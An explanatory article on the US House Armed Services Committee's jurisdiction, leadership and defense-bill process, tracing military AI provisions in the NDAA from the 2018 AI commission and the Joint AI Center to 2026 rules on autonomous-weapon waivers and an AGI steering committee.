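# The House Armed Services Committee and military AI: jurisdiction, leadership and the annual defense bill

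## What the committee controls, who has led it, and how the defense bill is written

The House Armed Services Committee (HASC) is the US House committee responsible for the Defense Department and the armed forces. Every year it writes the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets US defense policy. Congress has put much of its legislation on military artificial intelligence into that act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC) writes the Senate's version, and the two chambers must agree on a single text before it goes to the president.

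Congress created HASC in the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 by merging two older committees, Military Affairs and Naval Affairs. The new committee came into being on January 2, 1947, according to its *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2018). In the 119th Congress, the two-year term that began in January 2025, it has 57 members, 30 Republicans and 27 Democrats.

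### Jurisdiction and its limits

Rule X of the House's standing rules divides subjects among committees, and a bill goes to the committee responsible for its subject. Clause 1(c) lists sixteen subjects for Armed Services. AI is not one of them, but HASC has jurisdiction over military AI through three broad entries: the common defense generally, the Department of Defense generally, and "scientific research and development in support of the armed services." Another entry covers the department's tactical intelligence activities, which include much of the military's image analysis, but HASC shares jurisdiction over military intelligence with the House Intelligence Committee.

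Jurisdiction depends on who uses the system or pays for its development. HASC oversees how the Army tests an AI targeting tool, but not how a company tests a model before selling it to the public, even if the underlying software is the same.

Rule X assigns three related subjects to other committees. Civilian science, including most civilian AI research, goes to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and export controls on items such as advanced chips go to Foreign Affairs. The Financial Services Committee handles the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. HASC's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026) reserve "exclusive jurisdiction" over a list of subjects, including technology transfer and export controls, for the full committee, but this only separates its work from that of its subcommittees and doesn't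 reduce Foreign Affairs' jurisdiction.

The NDAA can still cover subjects that belong to other committees. It passes every year, which makes it attractive to lawmakers who want to attach other measures. The National AI Initiative Act, a largely civilian measure from the Science Committee, became law as part of the fiscal 2021 NDAA. A provision's presence in the NDAA is therefore weak evidence that HASC wrote it.

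HASC also cannot give the Pentagon money. An authorization sets policy and approves programs and funding levels, but the funds come from appropriations, which the Appropriations Committees write. HASC's predecessors did both jobs from 1885, when the House gave them military and naval appropriations, until 1920, when it returned these to the Appropriations Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that the NDAA provides no "budget authority," the legal power to commit funds, though it has been a fairly reliable guide to what Congress later appropriates. The fiscal 2025 act ran to 794 pages and authorized $883.7 billion.

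The distinction between authorizing and appropriating money matters less for AI than for ships. If HASC approves more for an AI program than the appropriators provide, the program gets the appropriators' amount. But many AI provisions order the secretary of defense to write a policy, report to Congress or stop a practice, and these orders bind the department whether or not Congress provides new money.

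### Chairs and ranking members

The chair comes from the majority party, and the ranking member is the committee's senior member from the minority party. Since 2015, three people have held the two posts between them.

| Congress | Years | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114th | 2015–2016 | Mac Thornberry (R-Texas) | Adam Smith (D-Washington) |
| 115th | 2017–2018 | Mac Thornberry | Adam Smith |
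| 116th | 2019–2020 | Adam Smith | Mac Thornberry |
| 117th | 2021–2022 | Adam Smith | Mike Rogers (R-Alabama) |
| 118th | 2023–2024 | Mike Rogers | Adam Smith |
| 119th | 2025–2026 | Mike Rogers | Adam Smith |

Thornberry chaired the committee from January 2015 to January 2019, the dates given with his article on the bill. His term began and ended in January because each Congress begins and ends in early January of an odd-numbered year.

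Republican party rules allow a member three consecutive terms at the head of a committee and count terms as ranking member toward the three. Thornberry reached the limit with two terms as chair and one as ranking member, and did not run for re-election in 2020. Rogers has served one term as ranking member and two as chair. He reaches the limit in January 2027 unless his party grants him a waiver. Democrats have no equivalent rule, and Smith has led his party on the committee since 2011.

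The chair's main power is over the agenda. Under the committee's rules, the chair refers bills to subcommittees, and legislation comes up for a vote only when the chair or a majority of members calls it up. The chair can also pull a bill back from a subcommittee if a majority of the members voting approves. The chair also proposes the draft that other members must amend, which matters more in practice.

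### The subcommittee that handles AI

HASC does its detailed work in subcommittees, and the one responsible for AI has changed its name three times since 2015. Reference works give different sequences of names, but the committee's own documents show the correct one.

The House Armed Services Committee (2015) called the subcommittee Emerging Threats and Capabilities in its January 2015 rules, and the name was unchanged in the Congressional Record's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services for the 115th Congress* (2017). By then the subcommittee was responsible for special operations forces, counterterrorism, cyber operations, information technology, and science and technology. AI was not listed separately but fell under the technology headings. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, chaired the subcommittee in 2017 and 2018, with James Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, as ranking member.

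When Democrats took the House in 2019, the two changed places. The committee also gave the subcommittee responsibility for military intelligence and renamed it Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities (House Armed Services Committee, *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services*, 2019). Its work now ranged from commando raids to basic research.

In February 2021, the committee split the subcommittee that oversaw cyber and intelligence into two panels, according to Defense One's *House Lawmakers Split Oversight of Cyber, Intel* (2021). One was Intelligence and Special Operations, and the other was Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems (CITI), which took over technology. In the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith, Langevin Announce New Subcommittee for the 117th Congress*, Smith and Langevin said they wanted a "more targeted focus" on fields such as AI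 and biotechnology. Langevin became CITI's first chair, and Stefanik was again the ranking member at first.

This change added AI to the committee's rules by name. The Congressional Record's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services for the 117th Congress* (2021) put Defense Department "policy and programs and accounts related to artificial intelligence" under CITI, wording absent from the 2017 and 2019 rules. The change was partly in name, since Smith and Langevin credited the old subcommittee with work on AI, but from 2021 it was clear which subcommittee would take up AI legislation first.

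When Republicans took over in 2023, they renamed the subcommittee Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation but kept its initials, according to Ballotpedia's *United States House Committee on Armed Services*. Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin chaired it until he left Congress in 2024, and Don Bacon of Nebraska succeeded him. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has been ranking member since 2023. Bacon and Khanna kept those posts in the 119th Congress.

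Some AI provisions fall outside CITI's jurisdiction. The full committee keeps the organization of the Defense Department and general acquisition policy, so a proposal to restructure the Pentagon's AI office could bypass CITI. The Strategic Forces subcommittee handles nuclear command and control, including any rule about AI in launch decisions. Tactical Air and Land Forces covers Army ground equipment and most fighter aircraft, which include much of the hardware that might carry autonomous software.

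### The staff

Members of the committee also serve on other committees, and its staff do most of the continuous work. The committee's activity report for 2017–2018 lists 82 people who served on the staff during those two years. By the end of 2018, 27 had resigned, leaving 55. The list includes clerks, lawyers and press officers as well as policy specialists, and it covers staff for both parties. The House funds committee staff separately from the defense programs in the NDAA. Under the committee's *Committee Resolution No. 4* (2023), the chair sets individual salaries.

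The staff director runs the majority's staff. Robert Simmons, who held the post when Thornberry became chair, resigned in June 2017, and Jen Stewart succeeded him in September. Paul Arcangeli was staff director under Smith in 2019, and Brian Garrett held the job by December 2022, when the House Armed Services Committee's *House Report 117-666* (2022) appeared. After Republicans won the House, Christopher Vieson became staff director in February 2023 and Garrett became minority staff director. The committee's rules print for 2025–2026 lists Geoff Gosselin, Vieson's deputy in 2023, as staff director.

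Professional staff members work under the directors, and each typically follows a few subjects. Thornberry (2021) describes their work on a bill in *The National Defense Authorization Act*, an article for the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*. They propose provisions of their own, drawing on hearings, briefings, visits to bases and companies, and problems left over from the year before. They also work on the wording of members' amendments and check it with other interested members. Later they meet their Senate counterparts to reconcile the two bills, and they refer only the substantive disagreements to the members. A few unelected staff members may therefore settle the final wording of a minor AI provision.

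### From the budget request to the committee's vote

Congress writes each fiscal year's defense bill during the previous calendar year, so it wrote the fiscal 2019 bill in 2018. Work starts when the president sends Congress a budget request, normally in early February. The Defense Department sends its own legislative proposals at about the same time. It can ask for an AI provision or for the repeal of one, but it cannot add text to the bill.

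The defense secretary, the service chiefs and other officials next defend the request at hearings before the full committee, and the subcommittees then examine it in more detail. CITI held its hearing on the department's "science, technology, and innovation posture" on May 14, 2026, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats. The hearings give members and staff reasons to change the bill's text later.

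The first draft consists of a subcommittee print for each subcommittee, covering the subjects it handles, and a chairman's mark, covering what the full committee keeps for itself. The chairs decide what goes into these drafts, working with their staff and usually in consultation with the minority. A provision is easiest to add at this stage, because a clause already in the draft stays there unless a majority votes to remove it. Each subcommittee has usually held its own markup, a meeting to debate, amend and vote on its draft, before the full committee meets. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page for the latest bill lists seven subcommittee prints but only one markup, that of the full committee.

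Any member of HASC can offer amendments at the full committee's markup. Members filed 335 for the fiscal 2016 bill and 420 for the fiscal 2019 bill, by Thornberry's count from committee records. By custom, an amendment that adds spending has to cut the same amount elsewhere. Custom also requires that any provision touching another committee's subject, whether in an amendment or the original draft, have a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. The chair of Financial Services or Foreign Affairs can therefore keep an AI provision on that committee's subject out of HASC's bill by declining to sign.

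Most amendments get no substantive debate. Staff negotiate the wording until both sides can accept it, and the committee then adopts the agreed amendments in groups, called en bloc packages, with one vote per package. The chair and the ranking member have the most influence over this process because either can keep an amendment out of a package. The sponsor of an excluded amendment can still demand a separate vote, or offer the amendment to make a point and then withdraw it.

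Thornberry estimates that the committee debates around forty or fifty amendments a year and settles about half of them by roll call. One-fifth of the members present can force a recorded vote, and nobody may vote by proxy. With 30 Republicans and 27 Democrats all voting, an amendment that every Democrat supports needs two Republicans to pass. For the fiscal 2019 bill, the committee took nineteen recorded votes on amendments, fewer than one for every twenty filed. Roll calls therefore provide little evidence of members' positions on military AI, and the names of sponsors are often more informative.

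The committee then votes on the whole bill, which usually passes by a wide margin. The vote was 60 to 1 in both 2017 and 2018. The committee sends the bill to the House with a written report, which can contain directive report language, meaning instructions to the Pentagon to provide a briefing or a study. Members can add such language at markup. It never becomes law, so the Senate does not have to accept it and the president does not sign it. The Pentagon generally complies anyway, because the same committee will write next year's bill.

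### From the House floor to the president

Before the House debates the bill, members send amendments to the House Rules Committee, which decides which the House may consider. Any representative can submit one, including members with no seat on HASC. Some submit ideas that HASC rejected, and others submit proposals they could not offer there because the subject belonged to another committee. These submissions give civilian AI measures a second way into the bill. The majority party dominates the Rules Committee, which can block an amendment outright or write a change into the bill through the terms it sets for debate.

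Members filed 355 floor amendments for fiscal 2016 and 752 for fiscal 2021, and the number the Rules Committee allowed rose from 135 to 407. Thornberry, by then in the minority, complained that the balance had tipped toward the Democratic majority. Of the amendments allowed for fiscal 2021, 46 percent had only Democratic sponsors, 11 percent had only Republican sponsors, and 43 percent had sponsors from both parties. Thornberry acknowledged that Democrats had also proposed more amendments.

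The House floor follows the same pattern as the committee on a larger scale. The House adopts most amendments en bloc and holds perhaps ten to twenty recorded votes on the contested ones. A simple majority can add or strike any provision if the Rules Committee has allowed the amendment. The House then votes on the whole bill.

SASC prepares its own bill, mostly behind closed doors, which makes the origins of Senate provisions harder to trace. The full Senate can also amend the text, but in practice it relies on unanimous consent to get through many amendments, so one senator can hold up another's proposal.

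Once both chambers have their texts, negotiators reconcile them, traditionally in a conference committee drawn mainly from HASC and SASC, with some members from other committees for the parts that concern them. In several recent years the leaders of the two armed services committees have negotiated informally instead. In both cases, staff resolve the minor differences and leave the rest to the chairs and ranking members, though party leaders may step in on the most contentious points. Negotiators can drop a provision that passed one chamber easily, reduce it to a request for a report, or add entirely new text. The joint explanatory statement that accompanies the compromise records which chamber a provision came from and how the negotiators changed it, so it is the best evidence of authorship for most AI provisions.

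Both chambers then vote on the compromise without amending it, so a member who dislikes one AI clause has to accept it or oppose the entire defense bill. Sending the text back is possible but rare. In July 2018 the House returned the fiscal 2019 compromise to the negotiators because it contained a revenue measure, which raised a problem about which chamber must originate such legislation. A corrected version appeared the next day. The House approved it 359 to 54, the Senate approved it 87 to 10, and the president signed it on August 13.

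The president faces the same all-or-nothing choice but can apply pressure earlier. While the chambers debate their bills, the White House sends each a list of objections, sometimes with a veto threat, and the negotiators have to guess which objections are serious. The list for the House's fiscal 2021 bill ran to thirteen pages and covered nearly sixty issues. When Thornberry wrote his article, presidents had vetoed the NDAA five times in 59 years, and each time Congress adjusted the bill and passed it again. In December 2020 Donald Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 act, which contained the National AI Initiative Act and several military AI provisions. Congress overrode the veto nine days later, and the act became law unchanged.

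## The fiscal 2019 and 2021 acts: a commission, a Pentagon AI office and a national AI law

In Thornberry's first three years as chair, which produced the fiscal 2016 to 2018 acts, HASC wrote little law that mentioned AI. His main project was acquisition, the process by which the Pentagon buys equipment, and several of the changes Congress made also affected software. Section 804 of the fiscal 2016 act created a faster route for programs that could reach the troops within five years. The fiscal 2017 act included much of the Acquisition Agility Act, which Thornberry had introduced in March 2016, and required new major weapons to have modular, open designs so that the department could replace one component, or its software, without rebuilding the rest. The fiscal 2018 act started trials of agile development, in which programmers release software in small, frequent updates. None of these changes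 singled out AI, but an AI model may need retraining every few months, which is difficult under purchasing rules meant for ships and aircraft that last for decades.

### Section 238 and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The fiscal 2019 act had two main AI provisions. Section 238 dealt with the Pentagon's organization, and section 1051 created an outside commission. In *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, took them as evidence of a more robust US strategy.

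Section 238 required the secretary of defense to set up activities to develop AI and move it into operational use. The secretary had one year to name a senior official to coordinate work on AI and machine learning, as Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018) explains. That official's duties included developing a strategic plan.

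According to the act's joint explanatory statement (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018), this provision came from sections 226 and 5201 of the Senate's text, and the House bill contained nothing similar. The House receded with an amendment, meaning that it accepted the Senate's provision with changes. The changes added guidance on governance and oversight, altered the deadlines and defined AI.

The definition, in subsection (g), lists five kinds of system or technique, and anything that fits one of them counts as AI:

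- a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that improves by learning from data
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or physical action
- a system designed to think or act like a human
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals

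The list is broad enough to cover a good deal of older planning software as well as neural networks. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces its wording, which is almost identical to the definition in a bill that Elise Stefanik introduced in March 2018, when she chaired HASC's emerging threats subcommittee. So although the provision officially began in the Senate, its most lasting part probably came from a House member. This is uncertain because companion House and Senate bills from December 2017 had already proposed a similar list.

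Congress meant the definition to serve only section 238. The section also required the secretary to define AI for the department by August 13, 2019, and the Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that the government still had no official definition. But later laws and White House guidance adopted the section's own definition by citing section 238(g), so it now applies to many programs unrelated to defense.

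The Pentagon itself created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The Senate's text of the bill, dated June 18, 2018, already contained the AI provision. Nine days later, the deputy secretary of defense ordered the department to establish the center under its chief information officer. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon asked Congress in June to let it shift $70 million to the center and expected the cost to reach as much as $1.75 billion over seven years. Section 238, as enacted in 2018, legally required the department to coordinate its AI work but did not name the center, which the department came to use to meet that requirement.

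The Senate also wrote most of the act's smaller AI provisions. Section 247 required intelligence reports comparing US and rival capabilities in fields that included AI, and section 252 let the Air Force use AI to speed up its supply of spare parts. The House's main contribution on autonomy was a restriction on Ghost Fleet Overlord, a program for unmanned ships. Its bill would have withheld money from the program until the Pentagon's research chief certified certain facts about it. The negotiators kept this as section 1047 but withheld only half the money.

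### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Stefanik's bill, the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*, proposed an independent commission to review advances in AI and recommend how the government should respond. She told FedScoop that American leadership in AI mattered to the economy as well as to national security. Three of the eight cosponsors listed by BillTrack50 were Democrats, including James Langevin, the ranking member of her subcommittee, and Seth Moulton, another HASC member.

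The House included the commission in its fiscal 2019 bill as section 1050A. The Senate bill had no equivalent, although Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto had introduced a separate Senate bill for such a commission in May. In negotiations, the Senate accepted the House provision unchanged, and it became section 1051. The American Institute of Physics' science policy news called Stefanik the key lawmaker behind the provision. Trump signed the act at Fort Drum, an Army base in her district.

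Between March and the final act, the House gave up much of the armed services committees' control over who would sit on the commission.

| Who appoints | Members in Stefanik's bill | Members in section 1051 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of defense | 3 | 2 |
| Secretary of commerce | 0 | 1 |
| HASC chair and ranking member | 4 | 2 |
| SASC chair and ranking member | 4 | 2 |
| Leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees | 0 | 4 |
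| Leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 15 |

Jurisdiction probably explains the change. The House had referred Stefanik's bill to four committees besides HASC, including Energy and Commerce. The commission was meant to study the economy as well as the military, so HASC and SASC could not easily claim sole jurisdiction over it. Thornberry, as chair, and Smith, as ranking member, each chose one commissioner.

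The commission's 15 members elected Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chair. Other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business. The membership brought expertise, but it also let executives of likely Pentagon suppliers recommend more Pentagon spending on AI.

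The commission's mandate covered US competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, data standards and ethics. It also covered the risks of military AI under the law of armed conflict, including the danger that a clash escalates into a larger war. The negotiators repeated their concerns about these risks in the explanatory statement, one of the few places where the fiscal 2019 record describes military AI as a danger as well as an advantage.

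Wording from Stefanik's bill made the commission an "independent establishment" of the federal government, which had the unplanned effect of subjecting it to the Freedom of Information Act. A federal judge relied on that wording in a December 2019 ruling, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued for the commission's records.

The commission delivered an initial report on July 31, 2019, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Game Is Afoot* (2019), and an interim report that November. The fiscal 2020 act, the first with Smith as chair, extended the commission by a year to October 2021. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era and urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It proposed raising federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion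 a year by 2026. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

### The fiscal 2021 act: a stronger center and the commission's proposals

The next large set of AI provisions came in the William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021. Congress named it for Thornberry as he retired, but Smith chaired HASC when the committee wrote it. The Senate approved the final text 84 to 13, according to Congress's record of the bill. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, mainly because it did not repeal legal protections for internet companies and because it provided for renaming bases that honored Confederate officers. After Congress overrode the veto, Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021)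 called the AI provisions the most substantial federal legislation on the subject to date.

Section 232 wrote the JAIC into section 238 of the 2019 act and had its director report to the deputy secretary of defense instead of the chief information officer, according to the summary *Modification of joint artificial intelligence research, development, and transition Activities*. The deputy secretary runs the department's daily operations and can give orders to the military services, while the chief information officer mostly has to persuade them. The House proposed this change before the two chambers negotiated. It appears as section 215, along with better access to data for the center, in a draft held by the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington.

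Two other sections strengthened the JAIC. Section 233 gave it a board of advisors, and section 808 let its director sign contracts directly, up to $75 million a year through fiscal 2025. Until then the center had depended on other offices to buy things for it. Crowell & Moring's *Advancing America's Dominance in AI* (2021) listed the contracting power among the act's main AI measures. Section 235 required the department to assess whether it had the expertise to ensure that the AI it bought was developed ethically and responsibly.

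The commission's influence on the act is easy to trace because the commission wrote its own legislative text. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published in March, included an appendix of draft provisions for Congress to use. When HASC met on July 1 to mark up the bill, Langevin, by then the subcommittee's chair, offered an amendment listed in the committee's log as "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA," using the commission's initials. Stefanik, now the ranking member, offered a second package of the commission's proposals. Both appear in the markup papers published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2020).

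Langevin's amendment mostly concerned personnel. It required training for the staff who hire programmers, data scientists and AI specialists. One-fifth of them had to finish it in the first year, and a further tenth each year until the share reached 80 percent. A trial program would let applicants for technical jobs submit samples of their work. The amendment also directed the department to offer online AI courses and reward those who completed them, for instance with a 24-hour pass for service members or up to eight hours of leave for civilians. Versions of all three proposals became law, though the negotiators widened the courses from AI to advanced technologies in general. Section 236, based on another of the commission's ideas, allowed the secretary to form a steering committee on emerging technology.

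HASC helped create a commission in 2018 and drew on the commission's draft text two years later. This gave the committee's small staff access to specialists it could not have hired. It also meant that parts of the committee's AI policy came from a body on which HASC's leaders had filled only two of 15 seats.

### Division E and the difference between writing and carrying

The longest AI text in the fiscal 2021 act was Division E, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It too went through the July 1 markup, but HASC did not write it.

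Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the chair and ranking member of the House Science Committee, had introduced the measure earlier in 2020 as H.R. 6216, according to AI Law Wiki's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat who sat on both committees, then offered it to HASC as an amendment. The amendment's opening findings repeat those of H.R. 6216 word for word. The drafters had not finished adapting the text. Most cross-references to other sections were still in brackets, and one pointed to a "section 201(b)(1)" that did not exist in the new division, where all sections had four-digit numbers.

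HASC put Horn's amendment, which set a national policy for civilian AI, in an en bloc package with 52 others and held one vote on them all. The package also contained Langevin's and Stefanik's AI amendments and dozens of unrelated defense items, such as a request for a briefing on special ammunition and a study of biological threats. Horn's AI division was in the bill when the House took it up on July 20 (Congressional Record, 2020).

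As enacted, Division E requires the president to run a National AI Initiative, with a coordinating office in the White House, a committee of federal agencies and an outside advisory committee. Section 5201 funds research institutes, and other sections assign AI work to the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The division required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published it in 2023, and companies now use it widely.

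The Defense Department has only a small part in this. Horn's text listed the department among 18 named agencies on the coordinating committee and required the annual budget report to go to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, not to HASC or SASC. The final law has a somewhat stronger military link. Horn's version gave the initiative four purposes, including maximizing the benefits of AI "for all American people." The enacted version, printed in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), replaces that purpose with coordinating AI research among civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

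Division E also added a second definition of AI to federal law. Unlike the five-part list in section 238, it describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The two definitions came from different committees, and both became law through the annual defense bill.

HASC mattered to the result because it agreed to carry H.R. 6216, which did not become law on its own, in the annual defense bill. That was the extent of its contribution, so counting Division E as evidence of the committee's views on AI would overstate HASC's interest in civilian research and its role in the NIST framework.

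### The Future of Defense Task Force

HASC was also running its own inquiry through the Future of Defense Task Force, which Smith and Thornberry set up in October 2019 with four members from each party. Its chairs were Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The members held hearings and briefings with officials, company executives and academics to examine whether US forces could meet the threats of the coming decades. They published their report in September 2020.

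The task force compared the effort needed on AI to the Manhattan Project. It proposed that every major weapons program consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before receiving money, and that all new major programs be ready to use AI and connect to the military's shared command networks. It also called for a global treaty, modeled on the Geneva Conventions, to limit civilian and military uses of AI.

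None of these became law in the form the task force proposed. The report was poorly timed, coming out two months after the House passed its fiscal 2021 bill. HASC also had no power over the treaty, because the Constitution leaves treaties to the president and the Senate. The closest later provision, from fiscal 2022, required the Pentagon to review where it could apply AI and set targets for doing so, which is much weaker than making every program consider an AI alternative.

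Task force members had more success with small requests made through the ordinary markup. Michael Waltz, a Florida Republican, used directive report language in the July 2020 package to request a briefing on whether AI could uncover the hidden owners of defense contractors.

### The fiscal 2022 and 2023 acts and the end of the JAIC

The last two acts passed while Smith was chair added to this framework without changing it much. Besides the review of possible uses, the fiscal 2022 act authorized a trial of shared data repositories that would let companies and researchers use military data to develop AI for the department. It also ordered changes to the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's cloud platform for building AI tools.

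The fiscal 2023 act required a five-year plan for bringing AI into military cyber operations. It also included the Advancing American AI Act, which covered AI use across the federal government and came from Gary Peters and Rob Portman, the leaders of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Like Division E, the Advancing American AI Act originated outside the armed services committees. It used the definition of AI in section 238(g), so the list negotiators had added to a Pentagon provision in 2018 now also applied to civilian agencies.

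By then the JAIC no longer existed as a separate office. In December 2021, less than a year after Congress had raised the JAIC's status, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). The new office absorbed the JAIC, the department's chief data officer and its Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, and was fully operating by June 2022. The Pentagon created and dissolved the JAIC by memo, although Congress had in the meantime written it into law and given it an advisory board and contracting powers.

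Section 238 outlasted the center, and in June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican on HASC, proposed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that would rewrite the section to put the CDAO in charge of the activities it requires.

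## The fiscal 2024 to 2026 acts: reporting on autonomous weapons and planning for advanced AI

Mike Rogers has chaired HASC through three defense acts. The latest, for fiscal 2026, has nearly three times as many AI measures as the fiscal 2025 act, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, written for government contractors. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, counts nearly two dozen in the fiscal 2026 act.

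These totals are rough because they depend on what counts as an AI provision. A search of section headings for "artificial intelligence" would miss the fiscal 2026 act's main clause on autonomous weapons, whose heading gives only the number of a Pentagon directive. It would also count the civilian sections in Division E of the fiscal 2021 act.

In the fiscal 2026 act, the armed services committees' own AI text is a subtitle (Subtitle D) of Title XV, on cyberspace, rather than a separate title. Judging by the summaries in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), nine sections of Title XV deal with AI, five of them in that subtitle. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, describes a title devoted to AI and other emerging technologies. This is probably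 sections 6601 to 6604, which concern the intelligence agencies. The two intelligence committees negotiated that part of the law and issued their own *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. Committees other than armed services also wrote the separate division on AI in the fiscal 2021 act.

### Directive 3000.09 and the duty to report

Congress added one reporting requirement on autonomous weapons in each of the three acts. All three concern Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains that a person must assess the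 surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon but does not have to control it manually. Once deployed, the weapon can operate on its own.

The directive also requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons at two stages. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before forces use it in operations, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must approve it. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review if there is an "urgent military need."

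The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress. The three acts did not change that power, but they required disclosure of how the department uses it.

| Act | What the department must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | In a briefing within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal 2025 (section 1066) | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver | Every year through December 31, 2029 |
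| Fiscal 2026 (section 1061) | Each waiver, with its rationale, the weapon it covers and how long it should last | In writing within 30 days of the waiver |

The disclosures go to the congressional defense committees, meaning the armed services committees and the defense appropriators. Each reporting duty covers something the others might not. If the department narrowed the directive so that a certain drone no longer needed review, it would have no waiver to report, but it would still have to explain the change under the fiscal 2024 clause. If it left the directive alone and granted a waiver, the committees would learn of it within a month instead of waiting for the annual report.

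The fiscal 2026 clause is also more durable than the annual reports because Congress put it into the permanent military code with no expiry date, as CustomsMobile's *10 USC 130g* (2025) shows. The notice must be unclassified, though the secretary may attach a classified annex. The same section added the department's legal reviews to the subjects of the annual reports, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

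None of these clauses bans a weapon, sets a standard for one or gives Congress a veto. A waiver takes effect before the notice is due, so a weapon could be in combat for weeks before HASC learns that the department waived the review. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department must state how long it expects a waiver to last but does not have to tell the committees if it extends the waiver, and that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in later annual reports. They suggest requiring notice of extensions and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

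The reports still matter because HASC writes a new bill every year. If the committee learns of three waivers for the same type of drone, it can hold a hearing, withhold money or write a restriction. The acts contain no evidence on whether it would do so. Proposals for the fiscal 2027 bill would go further by having Congress dictate part of the policy's content.

### The steering committee on advanced AI

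HASC approved its version of the fiscal 2026 bill 55 to 2 on July 15, 2025, as Goss reports in *The FY26 NDAA Passes out of Committees*. The full House was much more divided, passing the bill 231 to 196 on September 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The split seems to have been over issues other than AI. In *FY26 NDAA Highlights*, the committee's Democrats complained of "partisan riders and poison pills" and listed the southern border and domestic deployments among their objections. Negotiators removed or softened many of the disputed provisions, and Trump signed the compromise on December 18.

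Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act, the most forward-looking provision, ordered the secretary of defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are its co-chairs, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported when the compromise bill appeared. Most other members are senior officials of the military services, relevant under secretaries and officials responsible for AI, including the CDAO.

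The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Its report must include a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a forecast of the technologies that could lead to AGI. It must also analyze how such systems would affect military operations, training and resources, and propose safeguards that keep appropriate decisions under human control. Finally, it must assess how rival countries' AI might develop, whether those countries are pursuing AGI, and how the United States could counter the threats.

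The act does not define AGI. Kraus notes that an earlier version of the bill defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks." Without a definition in the act, the committee is not tied to wording that specialists dispute. It can also choose a definition under which AGI is still far off, or one that existing systems already meet, and that choice could determine how urgent its recommendations are.

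Basumallik and colleagues worry more about whether anyone will do the work. Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget, so the department has to take both from existing resources. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it could meet just three or four times before the report is due. Its members already have very large jobs and may pass the task to subordinates who can write a report but cannot settle a dispute between, say, the Army and the under secretary for policy. But similar committees have helped the Pentagon act on software modernization and autonomous systems, and a deadline from Congress gives officials a reason to spend time on a subject they might otherwise put off.

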